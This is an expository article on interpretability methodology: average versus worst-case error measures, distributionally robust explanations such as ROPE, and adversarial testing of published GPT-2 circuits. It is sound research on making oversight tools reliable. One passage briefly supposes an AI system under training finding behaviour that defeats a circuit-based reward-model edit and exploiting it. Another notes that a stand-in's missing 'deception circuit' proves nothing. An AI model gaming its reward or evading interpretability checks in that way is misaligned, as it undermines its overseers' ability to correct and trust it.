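# Should interpretability claims about neural networks be stated as worst-case guarantees?

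## What an interpretability claim says and how it is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's results on examples. People design the procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules. Its researchers usually claim that a simpler description, such as a short rule or a diagram of a few interacting parts, captures what the network computes.

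Researchers mostly test an interpretability claim by running the network and the claim's description of it on a sample of inputs and reporting how well the two agree on average. Some researchers want a proof that the description stays close to the network on every input in a stated range, or under any change in the mix of inputs. Such proofs are hard to get and sometimes turn out to be trivial, so it is not obvious that the field should ask for them.

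*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network, the field's aim, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. This definition leaves room for both views, because average agreement on a sample falls well short of prediction on arbitrary inputs but may be enough for some of the practical goals.

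### Models, circuits and patching

The network under study is the *model*, and $M(x)$ is its output on an input $x$. For an image classifier, $x$ is an image and $M(x)$ is a list of scores, one per category. For a language model, $x$ is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and $M(x)$ assigns a probability to each possible next token. To produce its output, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations.

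Most current language models are transformers, in which two kinds of component do most of the computation. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how each component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can replace one with another.

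An *explanation* is the simpler description, and $E(x)$ is the output it predicts for $x$. Many explanations take the form of a *circuit*, which is a subset of the model's components and their connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. Barez and colleagues explain that two attention heads do this together in a small two-layer transformer. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also carries a trace of B. At the second B, the later head locates the position with that trace and raises the probability of C, the token held there.

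To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the model by *patching*, which means replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with other values. They then check whether the behaviour persists. For example, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, should continue the prompt "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with "Mary". *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a procedure that first runs the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$, which has the same template but different names, and stores the activations. The model then runs on the original prompt $x$, but every signal travelling outside the circuit takes its value from the stored run. The result is $C(x,\tilde{x})$. If the circuit does what its discoverers think, the model should still rank "Mary" highest, even though the signals outside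 the circuit come from the corrupted prompt.

Other versions patch in zeros, or activations averaged over many prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the use of zeros has been criticised because such values may never have occurred in training. A circuit is *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour alone and *necessary* if removing it damages the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once. It typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

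### Four forms of claim

All these tests compare two outputs. Write the error of an explanation on input $x$ as

$$L(x) = \ell(E(x), M(x)),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is zero when the outputs agree and grows as they diverge. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For language models a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

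$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(x)\,\|\,E(x)) = \sum_y M(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{M(y\mid x)}{E(y\mid x)}.$$

The error $E(x)$ is large when the model gives substantial probability to a token to which the explanation gives almost none. For a circuit, $E(x)$ is $C(x,\tilde{x})$, so the error depends on a pair of inputs, and a full claim has to cover the patched-in values as well as the prompts.

A single error on a single input is not yet a claim about the model. Someone has to decide how to combine the errors. The usual choice is the expected error under one distribution $P$, the *nominal distribution* on which the researchers built or tested the explanation:

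$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[L(x)].$$

In their evaluation framework, Barez and colleagues mostly collect averages of this sort over a set of prompts, but they also advise looking at the inputs where an explanation does badly.

A percentile is more demanding. The 99th percentile of error is the smallest value $t$ such that $L(x)\le t$ on at least 99% of inputs drawn from $P$. It limits how common large errors can be, but doesn't limit the size of the error on the remaining 1% of inputs.

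Both of these take $P$ for granted. To drop that assumption, a researcher can name an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of distributions that the inputs might come from, and take the largest expected error over it:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[L(x)].$$

(The symbol sup means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach.) Or the researcher can dispense with probabilities, name an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Z}$ of inputs, and take the largest error on any of them:

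$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal{Z}}\ L(x).$$

Hadad and colleagues state their circuit guarantees in this last form. They pick some images and require the circuit and the model to differ by at most $\delta$ on all of the infinitely many inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of any of those images.

The ambiguity-set form becomes the uncertainty-set form when $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on $\mathcal{Z}$. The worst expected error is at most the worst single error, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. For any input $x$ in $\mathcal{Z}$, $\mathcal{Q}$ also contains the distribution that puts all its probability on $x$ and has expected error $L(x)$, so the worst expected error is at least the worst single error, and the two are equal. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) also point out in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if $\mathcal{Z}$ holds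 at least 95% of the probability under $P$, the largest error on $\mathcal{Z}$ is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of error under $P$.

### An example with a thousand inputs

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and an explanation gives the wrong answer on 10 of them. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, the average error is 0.01. The 99th percentile of error is 0, because the explanation is right on 990 inputs, but the 99.5th percentile is 1. A small change in the percentile a researcher chooses can therefore move the reported error from the lowest possible value to the highest.

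If the distribution can shift but no input can become more than 20 times as likely as before, each input's probability can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.02. The worst distribution gives each of the ten failing inputs a probability of 0.02, for a total of 0.2, and spreads the other 0.8 over the 990 inputs where the explanation is right. The worst expected error is therefore 20%. The worst error on a single input is 100%, because the uncertainty set includes inputs on which the explanation is wrong. Raising the limit to 100 times would make the worst expected error 100% too, since the ten failing inputs could then take up all the probability.

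The calculation works for any loss. With a cap of $1/\alpha$, the worst distribution gives the inputs with the largest errors as much probability as the cap allows, so it covers exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original distribution. So the worst expected error is the average error over that fraction, which financial mathematicians call conditional value-at-risk; *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) states the equality. Here $\alpha$ is 1/20, so the worst fraction is 50 inputs, and 10 of them are wrong, which again gives 20%. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) shows that the capped distributions are the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole. An error of at most 20% under the cap therefore means an error of at most 20% on every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, however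 the group is chosen.

So far the explanation was fixed and only the measure of its error varied. *Distributionally robust optimization* uses the same measure to choose the explanation in the first place:

$$\min_{E}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(E(x),M(x))\big].$$

The best explanation by this criterion has the smallest worst-case expected loss over the ambiguity set. Suppose a rival explanation in the example has an error of 0.03 on every input. Ranked by average error, the original is better, at 1% against the rival's 3%. But the rival's expected error stays at 3% however the inputs shift, while the original's can reach 20% under the cap of 20. The rival therefore ranks higher in the worst case, as it does for any cap above 3. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and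 variance of demand are known. The approach is intermediate between ordinary average-case optimization, where $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a single distribution, and robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome. Deciding which distributions belong in $\mathcal{Q}$ is a separate and harder problem.

### Range, certainty and mechanism

The four forms differ in what a claim quantifies over. This is separate from how certain anyone can be that the claim is true, and from whether the claim concerns the model's outputs or its internal workings. Discussions of rigour in interpretability often conflate the three.

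A researcher who draws 100 of the thousand inputs at random will miss all ten failures about 37% of the time and report an error of zero. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest error overall. Percentiles are easier to bound by sampling. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that someone who draws 1,282 independent inputs and sorts their errors can be 95% confident that the true 95th percentile is no higher than the error 96% of the way up the list. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 draws if the margin is 0.05 percentage points instead of one. These are *high-probability bounds*, which have a small, known chance of being false and hold only for the distribution the samples came from.

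A proof removes that chance, but it does not necessarily widen the range of the claim. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves bounds on the average accuracy of small models over one uniform distribution of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a worst-case bound on performance, which is fair in the sense that the proof sets the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out to the values that reduce performance most (*pessimal ablation*). But a model could satisfy such a bound and still fail on all of its rarest inputs. Below, a *worst-case guarantee* is a proven bound on error that holds for every member of a stated uncertainty set or ambiguity set.

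If a network had only a thousand possible inputs, checking a claim on all of them would prove it. A language model has too many possible inputs to check, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts.

Even checking outputs on every input does not establish what happens inside the model. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example that shows this, though they use it for another purpose. A network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six components whose outputs it combines by exclusive-or (the result is 1 when an odd number of them are 1). One component passes on $x_2$, two pass on $x_1$, two compute the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the last always gives 0. The repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The component that passes on $x_2$ reproduces this output by itself on all four possible inputs. So does a circuit made of one $x_1$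 component and one exclusive-or component, because $x_1$ cancels. The two circuits share no components, yet both have a worst-case error of zero.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on inputs from a stated distribution. A researcher can define $L(x)$ by the mismatch in the steps, and then make all four forms of claim about the steps too. However, most tests compare outputs, which are weak evidence about steps, especially when only one sample is compared. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single sample reveals very little about whether the circuit and the model run similar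 algorithms.

In larger models too, circuits with different structures can appear to compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had visibly different structures, but a circuit found on one kind of word mostly worked on the others, and the tests gave no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. They conclude that the search method picks from a set of interchangeable circuits, so finding one circuit is not the same as finding the mechanism.

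The error measure can also mislead in a more basic way, because patching disturbs the parts it is meant to isolate. Components inside the circuit receive patched signals from outside and may behave as they never would in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated search methods. It scored each circuit by average KL divergence, then checked on fresh prompts how often the circuit gave the model's own answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers less often. Some of these reversals are expected, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip the top answer and a bigger one can leave it alone. But the rate can also depend heavily on the choice of patch. In a separate set of hand-altered circuits for comparing years,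 it was 4.4% when the patches were activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. A worst-case guarantee based on a poor error measure would have the same faults as the measure.

### The case for guarantees and the case against

The first argument for guarantees is that averages hide rare failures. An average weights each failure by how often it occurs under the nominal distribution, regardless of its consequences. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add that rare inputs may not stay rare, because attackers search for them, and so does any optimization process whose objective they improve. Suppose engineers use a circuit to edit a reward model, the network that scores another AI system's behaviour during training. The system being trained may find behaviour for which the edit fails, and will then keep producing it. They concede that this is speculation until someone builds safety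 measures on circuits. But they did find hidden failures in two of the three published circuits they examined, which departed badly from the model on some ordinary prompts.

A guarantee over a region of inputs is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which inputs cause trouble. A defender of averages can propose a better test set instead, with more prompts that mention a kiss or a necklace if those cause trouble, as they did for one of those two circuits. But this works only once somebody has found which prompts to add. Hadad and colleagues make a similar argument for images, where a very small change to the input can break agreement that holds at any finite set of points.

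However, such a guarantee may be impossible to obtain. Programs that prove properties of a network over a whole region of inputs, known as *verifiers*, can be exact when the network is built from linear pieces, but in practice they usually compute looser bounds to save time. Hadad and colleagues ran theirs on standard vision models. A small circuit that is right on every input may also not exist, since components outside the circuit may be the ones that handle edge cases, as Barez and colleagues observe.

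Some guarantees are empty. Every model's accuracy is at least 0%, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that a proof with no content can establish such a *vacuous bound*. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, proving a better bound generally requires an explanation of how the model really works. Guarantees are therefore a good way to test whether we understand a model, but they are a poor substitute for that understanding.

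Other guarantees fall in between. They hold and are meaningful, but they make the explanation less simple. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives a small example, using a model that predicts heart disease. An explanation is a set of patient features that, once fixed, guarantees the prediction cannot change however the other features vary within an allowed range. When the other features could move only slightly, the explanation needed 29% of the features on average. When they could take any value in the range of the training data, it needed 61%, and the average computing time rose from about 130 seconds to 303. A doctor might reasonably prefer the shorter list, even though its guarantee is narrower. Kuhn and colleagues similarly object that robust optimization in general treats every outcome in the uncertainty set alike and can be too conservative to use.

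Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the precision an explanation needs depends on its intended use. They say a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but assurances about a safety-critical system require much more precision. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They suggest that the requirement might even vary within a single model, so that an explanation must be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input for safety but can be less faithful on the rest.

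## Simple stand-ins for a model, fitted against shifted data

One way to explain a model is to fit a much simpler one, such as a linear formula or a short list of if-then rules, to its outputs and study that instead. Researchers usually pick the simple model that agrees most with the original on average. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) proposed picking the one with the smallest worst-case error. Its method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), was an early explicit use of this minimax objective for explanations.

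Their motivating example has two perfectly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose they always take the same value. The model answers "yes" when $x_2 \ge 0$, but the explanation predicts "yes" when $x_1 \ge 0$. The explanation matches the model 100% of the time, although it uses the wrong feature. If the features become independent, the explanation is wrong whenever their signs differ, which is half the time if each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

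This kind of mistake matters because people often use explanations to judge whether a model will work on new data. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention experts who examined an interpretable medical model and found a rule that asthma patients were unlikely to die of pneumonia. That pattern may not hold elsewhere, and an explanation that replaced asthma with a correlated feature would have hidden the problem.

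### How ROPE works

Let $\delta$ be a list of amounts to add to each feature. Adding $\delta$ to every input gives a shifted copy of the nominal distribution $p$. ROPE applies distributionally robust optimization, and its ambiguity set contains one such copy for each $\delta$ in a set $\Delta$ of allowed shifts. Finding the worst copy can be intractable, so ROPE minimises an upper bound on the worst expected error:

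$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(E(x+\delta),M(x+\delta))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(E(x+\delta),M(x+\delta))\Big].$$

The left side applies one shift to all the inputs, while the right side applies the worst shift for each input separately. The right side can't be smaller, because an adversary who chooses a shift for each input can still choose the same one every time. The bound therefore covers many more distributions than the shifted copies. The distributions it covers form one kind of Wasserstein ball, an ambiguity set that limits how far probability can move.

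In the example, suppose the shared value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a shift can change one feature by at most 0.2. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 everywhere makes the explanation wrong on inputs that started between 0 and 0.2, which are 10% of all inputs. If inputs can move separately, raising $x_2$ also causes errors on those that started between −0.2 and 0, which brings the bound to 20%. A stand-in that uses $x_2$ has no error in either case. The minimax objective therefore selects the right feature, even though average agreement cannot distinguish the two features.

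The intended set contains shifts that change at most $s_0$ features, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose it because readers of an explanation often want to know what happens when a few features change. Someone checking for discrimination, for instance, might ask how a prediction changes with gender alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the right-hand side of the bound is at most $\epsilon$ and the loss is the absolute difference, changing one feature by up to $\delta_{\max}$ changes the predictions of the stand-in and the model by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.

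To make the computation easier, ROPE caps the total size of the changes at $s_0$ instead of limiting the number of changed features. This allows shifts that the original argument did not cover. With $s_0=1$ and $\delta_{\max}=0.2$, five features can each change by 0.2 at once.

For linear stand-ins, ROPE estimates the worst shift at each input from the slope of the error. For rule-based stand-ins, it tries a random sample of shifts and keeps the worst. Both methods can miss the true worst shift, so fitting an explanation this way does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

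ROPE also averages over the original inputs, so a failure confined to a rare group counts for little unless small changes in features move other inputs into that group. A different mix of inputs could make the failure common. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version of this. Suppose an explanation's overall error is within $\epsilon_0$ of the true model's, but its average excess error in some region is at least $d$. Moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the probability into that region then produces an excess error of at least $\lambda d-\epsilon_0$. If $d=1$ and $\epsilon_0=0.01$, moving a tenth of the probability produces an excess of at least 9 percentage points. A simplification that fails somewhere therefore can't be robust to every shift, and a claim of robustness needs to state the set of shifts it covers.

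### Did robustness cost anything?

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of about 31,000 US defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 hospital patients. Each dataset came from two places, such as two states or two Californian counties. They fitted explanations on data from one place and measured how well the explanations agreed with the model in both.

The researchers compared ROPE with three established methods. LIME and SHAP fit linear formulas near individual inputs, and the researchers combined several of these into an explanation of the whole model. MUSE produces a two-level set of rules. ROPE produced formulas or rule sets, either one for all the data or a separate one for each of several groups. The table shows how well each explanation agreed with a five-layer neural network, first on data from the original place and then on data from the new one.

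| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one formula | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several formulas | 79% → 74% | 70% → 69% | 82% → 76% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

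The older methods lost between 12% and 23% of their original agreement, and ROPE lost at most about 7%. The pattern was similar when the model was a support vector machine or a collection of decision trees. However, a poor explanation can also have a small drop. ROPE's single formula lost nothing on the school data, but its agreement was 57%, below SHAP's 59% after the shift. Always predicting the model's more common answer would score at least 50%.

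Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE gains robustness without giving up agreement on the original data. The versions with several rule sets support this, since they beat all three older methods on both the original and the shifted data. The single-model versions score below MUSE on the original data, which the researchers attribute to using one simple model for everything. But none of these comparisons shows how much agreement is lost by fitting for robustness, because the methods differ in other ways too. The paper doesn't test ROPE with the shifts switched off, which would be the natural control, or report the values of $s_0$ and $\delta_{\max}$. If the fitting works perfectly, fitting for robustness cannot improve agreement on the original data, because the stand-in with the lowest average error there is by definition at least as good as any robust one of the same kind.

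They also ran a test closer to the motivating example, using synthetic data whose correlations changed. ROPE's agreement fell by less than 10%, and the older methods did considerably worse. However, the labels were random, so the network had no real pattern to learn.

### What later work did with the idea

Later researchers applied the minimax idea to *recourse*, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision, such as a loan approval. The main worry is that the lender may retrain the model before the applicant acts. Lakkaraju, Upadhyay and Joshi worked on this problem in a 2021 paper, cited in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023). *RoCourseNet* (2022) simulates the worst change in the training data, works out the resulting model, and trains a recommender against it. More than 96% of its recommendations remained valid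 under data shifts, about 10% better than earlier methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys several other robust recourse methods, some of which use ambiguity sets of future populations.

Some of this work has moved away from the worst case. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) argues against worst-case certification because it rejects a whole range of model changes if a single one makes the advice fail. Its own guarantee is that the advice survives a chosen fraction of the changes, with a chosen level of confidence. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) uses information from several distributions during training to make both explanations and predictions more robust to shifts.

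### Simplified transformers that diverge on new data

The same failure appears when researchers simplify a transformer's internal parts. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that an attention head compares to select which earlier position to read from. One method kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most on 1,000 training strings, and another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

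With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified transformer made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed on new strings.

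In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the attention head read only from its highest-scoring position. This version matched the original closely except on strings nested more than ten deep, where it was slightly more accurate. The error was in the opposite direction this time, so someone who relied on this version would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

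They found similar gaps in larger transformers trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy earlier text, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, or in a separate task that required the model to combine familiar instructions with a verb it had only seen alone. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the results show that agreement can fall when the data shifts, but not how often this happens in large models.

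In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar unevenness in a linear stand-in for a network that predicts Californian house prices. The stand-in explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for the middle 80% of incomes, about the same for the highest tenth, and 29% for the lowest tenth.

If examples of the new data are available, researchers may be able to repair an explanation instead of preparing it for every shift. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On new data the model uses different directions in its activations, which the old dictionary fits less well, so Lim and colleagues realign the dictionary using about 2,000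 activations from the new data. In one prompt where GPT-2 should predict "American", the three features they examined pointed away from nationality words before the repair and towards them afterwards. ROPE needs no samples from the new distribution, but researchers have to guess the kind of shift in advance.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Some of the shifts ROPE allows produce impossible inputs. For example, if a yes/no feature has the value 1 for "yes", adding 1 gives 2, which means nothing. An explanation that has to match the model on such inputs may match it less well on real ones.

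Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how common such inputs are when explanation methods add random noise to census records. About 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, such as by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. The likely reason is that capital gains and losses are mostly zero, so noise makes each of them negative about half the time. ROPE's bounded shifts differ from this noise, so its rate could be quite different. In another experiment, Burger found that stand-ins fitted over a wide neighbourhood had twice the average error close to the input they were meant to explain.

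*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is extrapolation, since the model never trained on anything like them. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) similarly argues for restricting explanations to inputs that satisfy the constraints of real data. This restriction usually requires a second model to generate realistic inputs, and that model also needs to be checked.

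But a strict version of this rule would bring back the original problem. In ROPE's example, the two features differ only on inputs that are impossible under the nominal distribution, so excluding those inputs would leave no way to tell the right explanation from the wrong one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives evidence for both sides. Its experiments used classifiers that were at least 99.5% accurate on test data but behaved differently on unrealistic inputs. Because of that hidden behaviour, a standard method for assigning credit to features gave misleading results, but a method that stayed closer to realistic data could be biased when features were highly correlated.

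The objection is therefore right about some inputs and wrong about others. A negative capital gain will never occur, so a set of shifts can safely leave it out. A correlation between two features can change when a hospital starts treating different patients, so the set should include inputs that break it. Burger similarly distinguishes impossible inputs from unusual ones. The data alone cannot show which inputs are impossible, because a correlation that has always held so far may still fail later.

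### Matching outputs without matching the mechanism

ROPE compares only the outputs of the stand-in and the model, so even perfect agreement would not show how the model produces them. Lakkaraju and colleagues checked whether ROPE could recover a model's structure, but only for models that were simple formulas or rule sets. On the bail data, the distance between ROPE's coefficients and those of a logistic regression was 2.69, compared with 4.37 for LIME. A deep network has no comparable short list of coefficients to recover.

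Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in may contain features and circuits that do not exist in the original model. It may also lack some of the model's actual features and circuits, so researchers who find no circuit for deception in a stand-in cannot conclude that the model has none. Comparing outputs is still useful for predicting behaviour, and an auditor may be able to do it without access to the model's internals.

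Internal evidence can also help predict a model's behavior when the available inputs don't distinguish between two rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings like these, but they disagreed on strings with equal counts and bad nesting. A stand-in fitted to outputs on ordinary strings could not have revealed which rule a model had learned. Attention patterns on those same ordinary strings often did, because models with heads that tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule.

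However, these patterns were not always part of the mechanism. When Li and colleagues disabled attention patterns of one type, the models followed the nesting rule more closely. The effects of disabling attention on ordinary strings also correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the unusual ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found more support for causal analysis. Across several language tasks, the internal features that played a distinctive causal role in a model's behaviour best predicted whether it would be right on unfamiliar inputs.

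## Three language-model circuits tested on their worst inputs

A circuit consists of particular components inside the model, so proposing one is a more specific claim than fitting a stand-in to the model's outputs. Researchers have still accepted most circuits based on average scores. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took three published circuits and searched for the inputs on which each one differed most from its model.

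### The tasks and their average scores

The best known of the three circuits performs *indirect object identification* in GPT-2 small, which means completing the sentence about Mary and John with the name of the person who receives the gift. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by its logit difference, which is the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 less for the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

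The second circuit, also in GPT-2 small, compares years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) found that several attention heads read the start year and the multilayer perceptrons in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. The paper's score is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%, and the circuit scored 72.7% when the rest of the model received a prompt whose start year ended in 01.

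The third circuit comes from a four-layer model with attention heads but no multilayer perceptrons. The model reads a Python function and the start of its docstring (the text that describes the function's parameters) and has to name the next parameter. The original circuit of eight heads chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing. Adding three heads raised the circuit's score to 58%.

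The name circuit had already failed one worst-case test, which searched over components instead of prompts. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. Wang and colleagues found that this held when they removed heads at random or in whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads, they found removals that left the circuit's and the model's scores 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's entire score.

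### A million pairs per task

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one. They computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the patched circuit's for each of the million pairs.

Earlier tests of these circuits had paired prompts more carefully. In the name task, the corrupted prompt kept the original's place and object. In the year task, it kept the noun and century, and in the docstring task, it changed only the parameter names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore repeated the test on another million pairs that followed these rules.

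| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | 99th percentile | Largest | Mean, original pairing | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%. At 5.15 the probability is about 0.6%, and at 8.83 it is about 1 in 7,000.

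### Which inputs broke the circuits

With free pairing, the worst name prompt was "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". That would be a natural ending to the corrupted prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel then gives a drink. "Them" was the circuit's top prediction in eight of the ten worst pairs, which suggests that components outside the circuit help the model track who is present.

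Six of those ten prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and the other four mention a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the largest errors again varied considerably between groups, and the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. They suggest that some components outside the circuit stay inactive until a romantic object appears, but they didn't test this. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit could do worse on others.

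In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which defined a function with a parameter called `file`. The circuit usually predicted `file` even though the clean prompt did not contain it. This suggests that some parameter names trigger a signal outside the circuit. However, a breakdown of all the pairs did not confirm any general explanation for the failures.

The year circuit did better. Its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs, and its errors were predictable. They were largest when the clean start year was late in the century, because the corrupted year always ended in 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid end years, of which there are five after 1694 and 98 after 1601, the divergence between the two outputs would be $\ln(98/5)\approx 3.0$. For a clean start year of 1605, it would be only $\ln(98/94)\approx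 0.04$.

The figures for free pairing may be too high, though. The worst year pair combined "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a corrupted prompt about a voyage that began in 1601. Under the original rules, only the noun in the corrupted prompt would have been different, yet none of the million divergences under those rules exceeded 0.60, against 5.31 for this pair. The model and the circuit also gave their shared top answer, 95, almost the same raw score. Two of the ten worst name pairs have reported divergences above 13, even though the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's. The top token among roughly 50,000 must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so it can add at most about 10.8 to the divergence. The outputs listed for the original pairing fit their divergences, so those results are safer evidence.

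### Was free pairing a fair test?

Even if the figures are right, a defender of the circuits could call free pairing unfair. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how the model chooses between names, so their patches preserved the grammar of the sentence. A corrupted prompt with a different object and place removes information that the circuit was not meant to provide. The KL divergence also covers every possible next token. After "gave a kiss to", the model's second choice is often "her", which a circuit for choosing names need not reproduce.

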